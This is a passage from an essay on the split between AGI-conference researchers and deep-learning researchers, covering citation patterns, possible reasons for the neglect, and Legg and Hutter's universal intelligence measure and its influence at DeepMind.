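One of these four is Stephen Omohundro's paper from the first AGI conference, in which he argued that AI systems with very different goals would still tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. Two are from the 2025 conference, one proposing a cognitive architecture for groups of cooperating agents and the other on the energy efficiency of intelligence. The fourth, a 2019 article that Goertzel co-wrote for a journal on technological forecasting, is about decentralising AI, not about how to build a general intelligence.

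The reference list is very uneven. Genewein and colleagues devote a chapter to the mathematical theory of ideal agents and treat it as the upper limit of machine intelligence. But they cite no paper on NARS, OpenCog, Soar or LIDA, the systems that much of the AGI community spent their careers on. They also omit the books in which that community set out its ideas at length. Wang lists several by participants, including Joscha Bach's on a cognitive architecture and John Laird's on Soar, and neither of these is cited.

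A citation also doesn't prove that anyone read the paper. Genewein and colleagues disclose that language models helped with their literature reviews, so a model may have found the two papers from the 2025 conference. More often, the problem is a missing citation, which proves little because researchers don't cite most of what they know.

### How many citations should anyone expect?

The count of four references out of 226 may be low partly because the AGI conference is small, with an average of 45 papers a year at its first five meetings. Suppose one field publishes 50 papers a year, another publishes 5,850, and everyone picks references at random from the combined 5,900. Researchers in both fields would then take about 0.8 per cent of their references from the small field and 99.2 per cent from the large one. Those in the small field would seem to follow the large one closely, while those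 in the large field would seem hardly to notice the small one, even though neither group was neglecting the other.

By that standard, the DeepMind report cites the AGI conference fairly often. The conference's proceedings account for 1.8 per cent of the report's references. The three leading machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) account for 32 references, or 14 per cent, but they publish far more papers. The report cites two papers from the 2025 AGI conference and none that it lists as published at NeurIPS 2025, though some of the preprints it cites may have appeared there.

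A report about AGI has much more reason to cite the AGI conference than a typical paper about image recognition does, so it should cite the conference at well above the rate expected if references were chosen at random. Whether 1.8 per cent is low depends on how much of the conference's work is relevant, which the two sides would disagree about.

Deep-learning researchers can't read most of their own literature either. Hugo Larochelle, who sits on the NeurIPS board, told The Logic that he now tends to search the conference's online database and email the authors. When he started attending, the conference accepted a few hundred papers a year. In 2025 it accepted 5,858, which would take two years to read at eight a day.

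The DeepMind report also leaves out some of the best-known recent work on its own subject. It cites neither "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" (2023), in which Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues argued that GPT-4 showed an early form of general intelligence, nor *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues. Both came from the deep-learning side, so the division between the two communities can't explain their absence. Goertzel and Wang may sometimes go uncited for reasons unrelated to that division too.

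### Where other papers on AGI look for ideas

Papers that try to define or measure AGI have more reason than most to consult the people who popularised the term. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) analysed existing definitions, drew six principles from them, and proposed levels based on how well a system performs and how wide a range of tasks it can handle. Legg co-wrote it, so the paper had a direct link to the early community.

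Later papers often build on the *Levels* framework. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), also from Google, describes it as a first step towards precise measurement and names tests by François Chollet and by Hendrycks and colleagues as other recent proposals. "First step" may mean only Google DeepMind's own, and the paper acknowledges that the term AGI has a long history. Still, researchers at the AGI conferences had been discussing how to evaluate general intelligence since 2008, so anyone who dated the subject from 2023 would miss 15 years of work.

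Hendrycks and colleagues turned to psychology instead. They defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and based their test on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from patterns in the results of many different ability tests. The theory divides general intelligence into broad abilities such as reasoning, memory and visual processing. The test covers ten abilities, each worth 10 points out of 100. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 57. Both models, now well out of date, scored zero for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues had used tests designed for people and found much the same weakness that Wang pointed out in 2006.

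The paper's author list is more mixed than a simple division into two camps would predict. It includes Yoshua Bengio from deep learning, Omohundro from the first AGI conference, and Kevin McGrew, a specialist in intelligence testing. The paper is also unusual in drawing on psychology. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) notes that AI researchers have debated general intelligence largely without reference to the literature on human intelligence tests, which has its own definition of the term. If so, AI researchers have neglected a large, long-established academic field as well as a small conference, which makes it harder to attribute their neglect of the conference to something peculiar about it.

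Some papers cite members of the earlier AGI community directly. *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024), a survey on whether language models are all that AGI needs, cites a 2009 work by Stephan Bugaj and Goertzel in support of its lowest level, "embryonic AGI". Systems at this level usually equal or beat people at specific benchmark tasks, but Goertzel and his colleagues would have called them narrow AI. The reference would count as contact between the two groups in a tally of citations, although it leaves out the main distinction the AGI community wanted to make, between narrow AI and AGI.

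### What the AGI community reads

AGI researchers know what deep-learning companies are doing. The recent works by Goertzel, Bennett and the AGI Society described earlier all discuss those companies' models. Similar attention to NARS or OpenCog would be hard to find in the main deep-learning literature.

But these works are about deep learning, so they are not a fair sample of AGI conference papers. Many of those papers deal with logic, ideal agents or cognitive architectures and may cite hardly any neural-network research. Writing about GPT-4 also doesn't require much reading of the technical literature, since anyone can open ChatGPT and try to make it fail, much as Bringsjord did with his logic puzzle.

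Deep-learning researchers probably neglect AGI researchers more than the reverse. AGI researchers could hardly overlook systems that more than a billion people use and that many regard as AGI, whereas a deep-learning researcher can have a successful career without hearing of Pei Wang. This is a judgement about how visible each group is to the other, not a measurement. A raw citation count would be misleading, as the example of the two fields shows, because the small group would appear to pay far more attention to the large one even if both chose their reading in the same way.

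This one reference list shows that a major deep-learning laboratory's work on AGI can use the theory of ideal agents heavily while citing almost none of the community's systems. It can't show how common that pattern is, and because Legg, Hutter and Orseau are among the authors, it probably makes the contact look closer than usual. A few more lists from famous papers would not help much, because papers with "AGI" in their titles are rare and their authors are unusually interested in the subject. A fair test would need random samples of recent papers from both the AGI conference and the large machine-learning conferences.

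### Larger studies of the literature

Bibliometric studies, which count publications and citations, could in principle measure how much the two sides cite each other. The closest study is *China's Cognitive AI Research*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. CSET examined papers that Chinese scientists published in Chinese and English between 2018 and 2022, looking for work related to AGI. Most described routine applications, but CSET found a significant body of research on what it called AGI precursor technologies and concluded that China's stated aim of building AGI was genuine.

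That gives a very different impression from two titles in 5,630, largely because CSET included research that might lead to AGI, whatever its authors called it. Wang's guide to the field lists "human-level AI", "strong AI", "thinking machine" and "cognitive computing" among the related terms, so a search for any one label will miss a good deal. A broad search will include too much, because almost any advance in machine learning might turn out to be a precursor of AGI. CSET was also assessing China's intentions, and we can't tell from the Chinese papers' subjects whether their authors had read Goertzel or Wang.

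Citation data on individual researchers is crude. Rankless' *Ben Goertzel*, a profile based on the open database OpenAlex, lists 86 papers and about 1,100 citations, or roughly 13 per paper. It counts a citation only if the citing paper has itself been cited, which excludes much recent work. The total also doesn't separate citations in deep-learning papers from those by colleagues at the AGI conference.

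Cardon and colleagues' citation map came closer to the right method, but a community that publishes a few dozen conference papers a year would be unlikely to have anyone among the map's 100 most cited authors.

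## Why do deep-learning researchers rarely engage with AGI conference work?

A deep-learning researcher might never cite Pei Wang for any of several reasons, and a reference list can't show which. The researcher may find Wang's goal disreputable, his evidence thin or his programs useless, may dislike the futurists at the AGI conference, or may have thousands of other papers to read. In 2007 all of these reasons would have had much the same effect. Since then general AI has become a respectable goal and the field has grown enormously, so these reasons are easier to tell apart.

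| Suspected cause | What one would expect if it were the main one |
|---|---|
| Stigma on the goal | Deep-learning researchers start reading AGI work once the goal is respectable |
| Standards of evidence | They pass over designs that have no comparative scores |
| Lack of results | They take up the few ideas that help them and leave the rest |
| Association with futurism | They also avoid futurists who work on deep learning |
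| Size, speed and industry | They neglect other outside fields as well |

### The risk of looking foolish

Shane Legg told the journalist Cade Metz that anyone who talked about general AI around 2007 seemed "at best eccentric, at worst some kind of delusional, nonscientific character" (quoted in *Genius Makers*, Metz's book about the people behind deep learning). Legg was then working on general AI at IDSIA, a Swiss AI institute. In June 2007, he and Hutter listed some 70 definitions they had gathered from books and articles in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*.

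Goertzel remembered many researchers as being ashamed of their interest in AGI. He told Muehlhauser that he fully grasped this at the Bethesda workshop, where he realised that some even had research projects they kept quiet about. This kind of stigma can last even if few people think poorly of AGI themselves. A doctoral student who finds AGI interesting may leave it out of a paper for fear of being judged by the reviewers, who may be hiding their own interest for the same reason.

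Legg and Goertzel, though, were describing a stigma they had faced themselves, and both did so after events had made them look far-sighted. Goertzel's impression also came from people who had agreed to attend an AGI workshop. The stigma didn't prevent all contact. In *Is Google Secretly Creating an AGI?*, Goertzel (2007) describes visiting Google and talking with research staff, including Peter Norvig, the company's director of research. Investors were more open to AGI than universities were. According to Metz, Demis Hassabis told Legg that they could raise far more from venture capitalists than from academic grants, and the first line of DeepMind's business plan mentioned AGI.

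Neural networks also had a poor reputation until AlexNet. In 2013, according to *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025), LeCun, Bengio and others founded a deep-learning conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations. Good results can therefore end a bad reputation quickly. The comparison is a little unfair to the AGI community, because a contest could show that a method worked but not that general intelligence was a sensible goal.

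The stigma around pursuing AGI eventually lifted. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* dates the revival of interest to the 2010s, when companies such as OpenAI took up the term, and says that it later became central to their marketing. Heaven's *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time* (2025) also describes AGI's move from the fringe to the mainstream, and regrets it. If embarrassment had been the main reason deep-learning researchers avoided the AGI conference's work, they should have discovered it by now. Yet DeepMind's 2026 report on AGI cites none of the community's best-known systems.

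Some deep-learning researchers still dislike the term "AGI". *Artificial general intelligence is a Rorschach Test* reports that LeCun, then Facebook's head of AI, said on a panel, "I actually hate the phrase AGI." His reason was that people don't have general intelligence either, because human abilities are more specialised than we like to think. He was objecting to the concept, though, and had been giving talks on human-level AI since the mid-2000s.

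Stigma may still have an indirect effect, because people who skipped the AGI literature in 2007 went on to supervise many of the people writing today's papers, and students tend to cite what their supervisors cite. This plausible explanation would account for researchers neglecting the work out of habit, but not for any present reluctance to engage with it.

### No scores to compare

*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) gives the fullest account of how AI researchers came to judge one another's work by measured performance. Koch and Peterson interviewed 45 people, including the officials who introduced the practice, and read archives and old editorials. They also searched for keywords related to five approaches to AI in 90,000 papers published at 14 leading venues between 1993 and 2018, and estimated how fast papers on each approach were appearing and when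 that rate changed.

In their account, AI researchers had many ideas during the field's first three decades but no agreed way to choose between them. The US defence research agency, DARPA, gave a few elite groups large grants with few conditions. The leaders of rival schools disagreed about what intelligence was and demonstrated their ideas on toy problems. When the promised advances failed to arrive in the 1980s, much of the funding disappeared.

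In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager with a small budget for speech recognition, proposed a competition. Every team would build a program for the same task, and the organisers would test the programs on recordings that none of the teams had seen. The team whose program transcribed the most words correctly would win the grant, but every team had to share its methods. At the first competition, in 1987, a statistical model from BBN Technologies narrowly beat a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon. Five more teams took part the following year, and the statistical approach won easily.

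Counting correct words was a crude measure because it ignored what the words meant and how much they mattered. But within two years it settled a dispute that decades of argument had not resolved. Other branches of AI copied the idea, and beating the previous best result became nearly a requirement for publication at the main machine-learning conferences. Koch and Peterson say benchmarking gave AI scientists a clear role as engineers who worked on specific tasks and were no longer building "holistic general AI".

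A design for a whole mind fits badly into this system. One example is *Toward the Starting Line*, a paper on what it would take for AGI research to become mainstream, which Alpcan, Erfani and Leckie (2017) call speculative. They propose an architecture of many complex cell-like modules and explain how control theory and signal processing might contribute to it, but they don't compare it with any other system. They also acknowledge that mainstream AI has a strong experimental tradition, while people regard AGI's few conferences and journals as niche and more philosophical.

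Goertzel defended that difference in 2012 on Hacker News, a site popular with programmers, after someone compared the AGI conference unfavourably with ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. He agreed that his conference had a higher ratio of speculative ideas to technical results, and said this was intentional because AGI was at an earlier stage than machine learning and he thought it needed freer thinking across more disciplines. He expected the proportion of strong technical results to look more like that of a machine-learning conference in 10 to 15 years. The critic suggested NIPS as a better comparison, because its founders had also wanted to bring several disciplines together and its papers were still technically strong.

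That answered the point about disciplines better than the point about the stage of development, because part of Goertzel's difficulty was that nobody knew how to evaluate an unfinished system. In a survey of the field for the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel wrote that recognising human-level AGI might be fairly easy (a robot could graduate from a university, for example), but that measures of partial progress were "controversial and problematic". A test that only human-level AGI could pass does not help funders choose between current projects.

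Tests of single tasks can also penalise breadth. Suppose there are ten tests, each marked out of 100, and ten specialised programs that each score 95 on a different test and zero on the rest. A general program that scores 60 on every test averages 60, while each specialist averages 9.5, but the general program comes second on all ten tests. Its designers would have trouble publishing in a field that mostly rewards first place.

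But benchmarking did not rule out tests of generality. Someone could have combined the ten tests and ranked systems by their average score. The AGI conference researchers discussed evaluation a great deal but didn't settle on a test that everyone had to take. François Chollet, a deep-learning researcher, later produced the ARC-AGI puzzles, and the leading companies competed on them. The AGI community might have gained more attention by producing a test of its own.

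Deep learning's standards weren't higher in every respect, either. Statisticians recommend keeping test data locked away, because repeated testing against the same data can lead people to tune their systems to its quirks. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* notes that machine-learning researchers put their test data on the internet, which shouldn't have worked but did. Koch and Peterson describe how Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht, accepting an award at NeurIPS in 2017, compared deep learning to alchemy because so few people understood why its methods worked. LeCun replied that ignoring a successful method for lack of a theory was like looking for lost car keys under a street light after dropping them somewhere else. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a field in which performance matters most and basic terms such as "intelligence" and "understanding"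 remain ambiguous. Wang had spent years trying to define intelligence carefully, but such work brought little professional reward.

Koch and Peterson's evidence on the neglect of AGI research is indirect, because the AGI conference is not among their 14 venues. They found that papers on neural networks multiplied after 2013 while the number on other approaches stayed roughly level, which they count as a decline because the field as a whole was growing so fast. Researchers drifted away from support vector machines even though these had excellent scores and elegant theorems. So an AGI paper with respectable results would probably have gone unread too, unless its system had come first.

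### Nothing to use

The least flattering explanation is that the AGI community produced little that other people could use. Someone training a neural network in 2014 could try a new technique from another laboratory and see within days whether it reduced the error. OpenCog and NARS offered nothing that could be tested this way. Goertzel himself told Muehlhauser in 2013 that AGI had not yet had a dramatic success, only "diverse, modest successes".

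Deep-learning researchers neglected this work partly because of how the AGI community defined its goal. Alpcan and colleagues mention a joke among AI researchers that once somebody solves a problem, it no longer counts as AGI. If playing chess and labelling photographs are only narrow AI, a group pursuing general intelligence has few ways to show partial progress.

Engagement also depended on what the AGI community produced. Researchers can use a definition or theorem without accepting its author's other views, but a cognitive architecture is much harder to borrow from because its memory, reasoning and control depend on one another. For instance, a researcher who wanted to use NARS's method of weighing evidence would first have to express the problem in Wang's logical language. This difference helps explain why some deep-learning researchers read Legg and Hutter's mathematical work on intelligence,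 despite its AGI label, but mostly did not read about the architectures.

AGI researchers reply that they never had the means to produce big results. In an interview covered by Mind Matters' *Are We on the Cusp of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)?* (2020), Goertzel named a lack of funding and unsuitable computing infrastructure as the main obstacles. This explanation deserves serious consideration because neural-network researchers could correctly have said the same before 2012.

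Koch and Peterson give some support to the complaint about hardware, writing in their history that rival methods could not exploit graphics chips or huge datasets as fully as neural networks could. These chips are fast because they perform the same simple operation on thousands of numbers at once, and training a network consists largely of such operations. A program like NARS selects a belief, combines it with another and then selects what to process next, so each step depends on the one before. Nvidia had designed its chips for video games, and they happened to suit neural networks much better, regardless of which approach was closer to general intelligence. The gap in money was at least as wide. Koch and Peterson put AI spending by Google, Microsoft and Meta in 2022 at 20 billion dollars or more, over three times what the US government spent.

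This defence has two problems. First, most respondents to the 2009 AGI survey did not expect even a vast budget to help much, so they did not see lack of money as their problem at the time. Second, neural-network researchers had small successes well before they had large computers. LeCun's results with cheques and photographs of toys gave outsiders some reason to think that a bigger network would do better. The AGI projects had no comparable small success, and a shortage of money explains that less well than it explains the lack of a large one.

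Nobody has given a system like OpenCog the resources of a modern language model, so its supporters may still be right about what it could do. But a deep-learning researcher has no way to take that possibility into account when deciding what to read.

### Immortality and the singularity

People who looked up the AGI community around 2010 would quickly have come across beliefs that many scientists found strange. At the 2009 Singularity Summit, a meeting about the prospect of machines overtaking human intelligence, Goertzel recalled that his 2006 talk had been called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity". He said he now had seven years left, though the forecast had always depended on people really trying. The reporter for The New Atlantis (2009) found this funny. Goertzel was also vice chairman of Humanity+, a transhumanist organisation, which favours using technology to overcome human limits.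 *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) begins with what the two agreed on, including that the right technology could prevent involuntary death and that people could enhance themselves by merging with machines.

None of this affects the quality of a paper on uncertain reasoning, but readers have to decide what to ignore before they know which papers are good, and a forecast of the singularity by 2016 gives them an easy reason to stop reading. The conference's programme was more mixed than its reputation suggests. The speakers named in Logic List's announcement of the 2012 meeting included Margaret Boden, a distinguished historian of cognitive science, and Angelo Cangelosi, an expert on robots that learn as children do, as well as Nick Bostrom and the robot maker David Hanson.

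*The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), by computer scientist Timnit Gebru and philosopher Émile Torres, is named after an acronym for seven movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind much of the pursuit of AGI come from the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century, and that its racist, ableist and other discriminatory attitudes are still widespread among people trying to build AGI. In their view, the results harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps the builders avoid accountability. They urge researchers to work on defined tasks, for which they can develop safety procedures, instead of on a machine that is supposed to know everything.

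One reply to Gebru and Torres is that people want AGI for more varied reasons. Gubrud was worried about the military balance, Rosenbloom came to the conferences from academic work on Soar, and the Dartmouth proposal is older than most of the seven movements. Gebru and Torres allow for some of this by writing about "much of" the goal. Another reply is that an idea's origins don't determine its worth. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, both committed eugenicists, developed the basic methods of correlation, and machine-learning researchers of every political view depend on them. That comparison is limited, because Gebru and Torres are criticising a goal rather than a tool, and the values of the people pursuing a goal matter more. A reader who doubts the link with eugenics can still accept their advice to build systems for defined tasks, because it doesn't depend on the history.

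Distaste for futurism is a weak explanation for why deep-learning researchers ignored the AGI conference. The companies that Gebru and Torres criticise build deep-learning systems. DeepMind found its first investor, Peter Thiel, after Hassabis spoke at the 2010 Singularity conference, where Goertzel had spoken the year before. Deep-learning researchers who refused to associate with futurists would have had to avoid some of the field's largest employers. Futurism may well have put off university researchers who disliked both groups, but it can hardly have mattered much to everyone else once good jobs were available.

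### Too much to read

When a field grows fast enough, its researchers neglect outside work without having any opinion of it. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), an interview study of language technology researchers, describes how this happened in their field. Older researchers remembered conferences where everyone knew each other and DARPA funding that didn't require results. They judged a demonstration by whether a machine had done such a thing before. By the late 1990s and early 2000s the community had become too big for that, and some interviewees thought benchmarks had spread because people could no longer keep track of progress through their friends.

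On this account, deep-learning researchers demand scores partly because their field produces so many papers. A researcher with five thousand papers to read, rather than fifty, can't study every unfamiliar design for a mind and needs a quick way to rank papers, such as a table of error rates. AGI papers take longer to judge than most and give that researcher less reason to start reading.

Industry strengthened the pressure. A scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that adding data and computing power was the path of least resistance because it guaranteed some improvement, while an intellectual breakthrough was unpredictable. A company that can reliably improve its systems this way has little reason to pay its staff to study NARS.

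If size and speed are responsible, AI researchers should also have drifted away from fields that have nothing to do with AGI. *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research* (Morgan Frank, Dashun Wang and colleagues, 2019) used Microsoft's database of academic papers to trace citations between AI and other fields since 1950. It found that early AI researchers cited philosophy, geography and art heavily, whereas modern ones cite mathematics and computer science most. According to a summary of the study, AI research also came to rely less on psychology and cognitive science. Frank's *The evolution of AI research and the study of its social implications* adds that industrial laboratories have overtaken universities as the field's central hubs and that scientific impact within AI has become less diverse.

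AI researchers' apparent loss of interest in psychology is the best evidence that the AGI community was not singled out. Psychology is a large, respectable subject with plenty of experiments, and no one fears for their career after citing it. If AI researchers were neglecting it too, general reading habits must explain some of the neglect of AGI work. The loss of interest in psychology may even have contributed fairly directly, since many AGI designs borrow from cognitive science and won't appeal to readers with no interest in that subject.

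But Frank and colleagues compared whole fields. A citation of Wang's work on NARS would normally count as a citation of computer science, so we can't tell from their figures whether AI researchers neglected the AGI conference more than similar work closer to their own. Computer science has also grown enormously since 1950, so some of the trend may be due to there being far more of it to cite.

The size of the deep-learning field can't be the original cause either. In 2007 the group around Hinton, LeCun and Bengio was small, and its members had time to read widely. They could have known the AGI literature but mostly seem not to have used it. The number of deep-learning papers grew rapidly only later, which made researchers less likely to go back to that literature.

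### Since the laboratories adopted the goal

Of the five explanations, stigma and futurism have lost most of their force. A researcher at a leading company can now talk about AGI, or even the singularity, without risk of seeming delusional to colleagues. Some prominent machine-learning researchers have also been willing to appear in the AGI community's own journal when asked a question that interested them. The 25 contributors to a discussion of how to define AI in the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* (Monett, Lewis and colleagues, 2020) included Chollet, the reinforcement-learning pioneer Richard Sutton and Tomáš Mikolov, whose work at Google helped show how much a network can learn from unlabelled text.

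AI companies now share the AGI community's goal and use its word for it, but they still judge work by different standards. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) examined the benchmarks that AI developers highlight when they release models. Many of the benchmarks' creators present results as signs of progress towards AGI and claim to measure knowledge or reasoning broadly, though they test mostly science and mathematics. They pay less attention to whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a later version of Koch and Peterson's study, suggests why this is hard to change. Benchmarks reward accuracy, at which large networks excel, and the networks are too opaque to judge easily in any other way.

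Ideas can also gain attention without high benchmark scores. Hutter's uncomputable ideal agent has never topped a leaderboard, yet it matters a good deal in DeepMind's report. Hutter helped write the report, which weakens the example, but his theory also offered a precise definition that other people could argue about and build on. Usefulness therefore seems to explain which AGI ideas reached deep-learning researchers better than benchmark scores do. The size of the field better explains why hardly any of them looked for more.

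If deep-learning researchers ignored the architectures because they contained little of use, they have lost little, but if they were just too busy to read about them, the old proceedings may contain good ideas. Continual learning would be a fair place to check, because Wang had identified the problem by 2006 and deep-learning researchers now have agreed ways of measuring it. Someone could build the NARS method of weighing evidence into a network's memory and see whether the network forgets less. Lack of time is also becoming a weaker excuse, since a language model can go through every paper from the AGI conferences in an afternoon.

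## Which people and ideas crossed between the two groups?

Before Shane Legg gave the AGI community its name, he had worked for Goertzel at a start-up called Webmind, as Goertzel mentions in his account of the term. Legg then took a doctorate under Hutter, who had joined Schmidhuber's group at the Swiss institute IDSIA in 2000. IDSIA was one of the few places where a student could learn about both ideal agents and neural networks. Legg's 2008 thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, won $10,000 from the Singularity Institute. He later moved to a neuroscience unit that Hinton had founded at University College London, where he met Demis Hassabis in 2009.

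The following year Legg, Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind, with AGI as its stated aim. It still took some courage to say so in public. A feature reprinted by the Society of Petroleum Engineers describes Hassabis on a conference stage in San Francisco that August, pausing mid-sentence before he said "AGI". Legg recalls in podcast excerpts collected as *DeepMind* (2022) that researchers of the time would roll their eyes at the idea and walk away, and that some of them later applied for jobs at DeepMind.

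Legg clearly moved from one group to the other, but it is harder to establish whether the AGI community's ideas moved with him. The best place to start is the measure of intelligence that he and Hutter developed while he was a student.

### Scoring an agent in every possible environment

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, treated intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in many different environments. To measure this, they borrowed a method from tests of animals. Experimenters can't explain a test to a rat, so they reward it with food when it does the right thing. In Legg and Hutter's version, the agent acts, the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward, and the cycle repeats. Almost any task fits this pattern, from a maze to a game of chess. The rewards in one environment never total more than 1, and the agent's score there, V, is its expected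 total reward.

The agent's intelligence is a weighted sum of its scores:

intelligence = sum over all environments μ of 2^−K(μ) × V(μ)

K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, as in AIXI. Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits. Their weights would be 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8.

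| Agent | Score in A (weight 1/2) | Score in B (weight 1/4) | Score in C (weight 1/8) | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Generalist | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.25 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.55 |

The specialist loses even though it is perfect in the most heavily weighted environment. Legg and Hutter's real example of a specialist was Deep Blue. They pointed out that Garry Kasparov would remain a formidable player if someone changed the rules of chess, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it. Deep Blue would score very high in one environment and low in all the others, and chess is complex enough that its weight is small.

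The environments can't all have equal weight, because giving infinitely many of them the same positive weight would make the sum infinite. Legg and Hutter justified favouring simple environments with Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is the best one. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8, and its fifth term is 58. Intelligence tests count 10 as correct, so they reward a preference for simple rules. Legg and Hutter wanted their measure to do the same on average.

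### Why nobody can calculate the full score

The obstacle is that no program can work out K for every string of bits. Suppose one could, and that it was 10,000 bits long. A slightly longer program, of perhaps 11,000 bits, could use it to check strings in order and print the first one whose K is over a million. But by definition, no program shorter than a million bits can print that string, so the first program can't exist. People can find short programs for a given environment, but there is no general way to prove that they have found the shortest.

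Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, avoided having to calculate K by generating environments from random programs. If a computer chooses every bit of a program at random, the chance of getting a particular program of ℓ bits is 2^−ℓ, so shorter programs turn up more often, in the right proportion. Legg and Veness then ran an agent in each environment and averaged its rewards.

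Legg and Veness needed a programming language in which almost any random sequence of symbols is a valid program. They chose BF, which has eight commands, and added a ninth for randomness. Some programs never finish, and no method can always identify them in advance, so they discarded any that took more than 1,000 steps in a turn. About 90 per cent stayed within the limit. They also ran every program twice, the second time with rewards and penalties swapped, so an agent acting at random would score zero. Legg gave DeepMind as his address on the paper, so he was still working on the measure after founding the company.

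Legg and Veness acknowledged the deeper difficulty that the choice of language affects the weights, because it changes the length of each program. A language built for lists would favour environments with lists, and one built for logic would favour environments with logical rules. In the toy case, suppose a different language left environment A at 1 bit but needed 3 bits for B and 4 for C. The weights would become 1/2, 1/8 and 1/16, and the generalist's total would fall to 0.25 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.40. The specialist would still have 0.50 and would now count as more intelligent.

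Legg and Hutter had argued that it matters little which reference machine (the idealised computer that runs the programs) is used, because any general-purpose language can imitate any other with a fixed amount of extra code. That holds for long strings, where a few hundred extra bits are a small part of the total, but it is less reassuring for their measure, where a few bits can reverse a ranking. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Hutter and Jan Leike, another of his doctoral students, concluded that the measure is entirely subjective because it depends on the reference machine. Bennett goes further and objects to measuring software on its own. Whether a program succeeds depends on the machine that runs it and the world it acts in, so he would measure the three together.

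*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the measure's aim of linking intelligence to good decisions across a wide range of environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor behind its weights. The weights do have an odd effect, because most of the score comes from tiny abstract puzzles with no commercial value. An environment that takes only 20 bits to describe already has a weight of about one in a million, and an office or a kitchen would presumably take many more bits.

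### What reached DeepMind's systems

DeepMind's first famous result looks much like a practical version of the idea. In *Human-Level Control through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015), Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues applied one learning method to 49 Atari games, without adjusting it for individual games. It received only the pixels and the score, and it reached more than three quarters of a professional tester's score on 29 of the games. Mnih and colleagues described a single algorithm with a wide range of abilities as a central goal of general AI, citing Legg and Hutter. Legg and Joel Veness were co-authors of the paper.

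Still, the measure didn't specify how to build the system. The method combined a deep network with Q-learning, a technique from the 1980s for estimating how much future reward an action will bring. The team also trained a new network for each game, so the learning method was general but each trained network was specialized for one game. This departs from the theory less than it seems to, because AIXI is a learning method too. Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI should be compared with a network's design and training procedure, not with one trained model.

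A second possible sign of influence is DeepMind's long attachment to reward. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, argued in *Reward Is Enough* (2021) that maximising reward could by itself produce general intelligence. Raia Hadsell, who ran robotics at DeepMind, asks in the excerpts from *DeepMind* where such a reward would come from. Silver answers that almost any reward would do if the environment were complex enough. This is close to the idea behind AIXI, and in 2011 Silver had helped Veness and Hutter build a small approximation of AIXI that learned simple games such as noughts and crosses. But he had also studied under Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, who co-wrote *Reward Is Enough*. Sutton's influence would explain Silver's views at least as well as Hutter's would.

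Legg later became less committed to the measure. In 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, that it had clarified his thinking about intelligence as both performance and breadth, but that the choice of reference machine remained unsolved. He now thought human intelligence in a human environment was the natural standard. He would test for AGI with a large collection of tasks that people can do, and then invite critics to search for one that the machine couldn't. *Levels of AGI* uses separate scales for performance and generality, the two qualities that the 2007 measure combined in a formula.

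The mathematics has since returned as background. Genewein and colleagues use the measure to support their talk of AGI and superintelligence as regions on one continuous scale, though they say they don't intend it literally. They compare the theory to thermodynamics, which explains the limits of engines but is not a recipe for building one. They concede that the theory has not driven most of the recent progress in AI. This concession deserves a lot of weight because Legg and Hutter, who had every reason to claim more, co-wrote the report.

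### Compression and language models

Legg thinks language models match AIXI more closely. AIXI combines a predictor, which estimates what will happen next, with a search through possible actions. He thinks a sufficiently good predictor solves much of the problem, and that adding search and a reward signal turns it into a general agent. He told Patel that this was more or less what had happened, after Patel reminded him that his thesis had proposed testing intelligence by compression, including the ability to fill in missing words. Developers train language models in roughly this way.

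Prediction and compression are essentially the same task. If a predictor gives the next symbol a probability of p, an efficient code can store that symbol in about −log₂ p bits. Three symbols given probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 would take 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 bits. With a better predictor that gave each of them 1/2, they would take only 3. Developers train a language model to minimise the average of this quantity, so pretraining makes the model a better compressor, whether or not they think of it that way.

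Hutter took this connection seriously early on. In 2006 he launched a 50,000-euro prize for compressing human knowledge without losing any of it, according to Lex Fridman Podcast's *Marcus Hutter*. He raised the sum to 500,000 euros in 2020, when he was working at DeepMind. He later co-wrote *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang and colleagues, 2023), which tested the connection on Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion weights.

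| Data | Chinchilla | Standard compressor for that kind of data |
|---|---|---|
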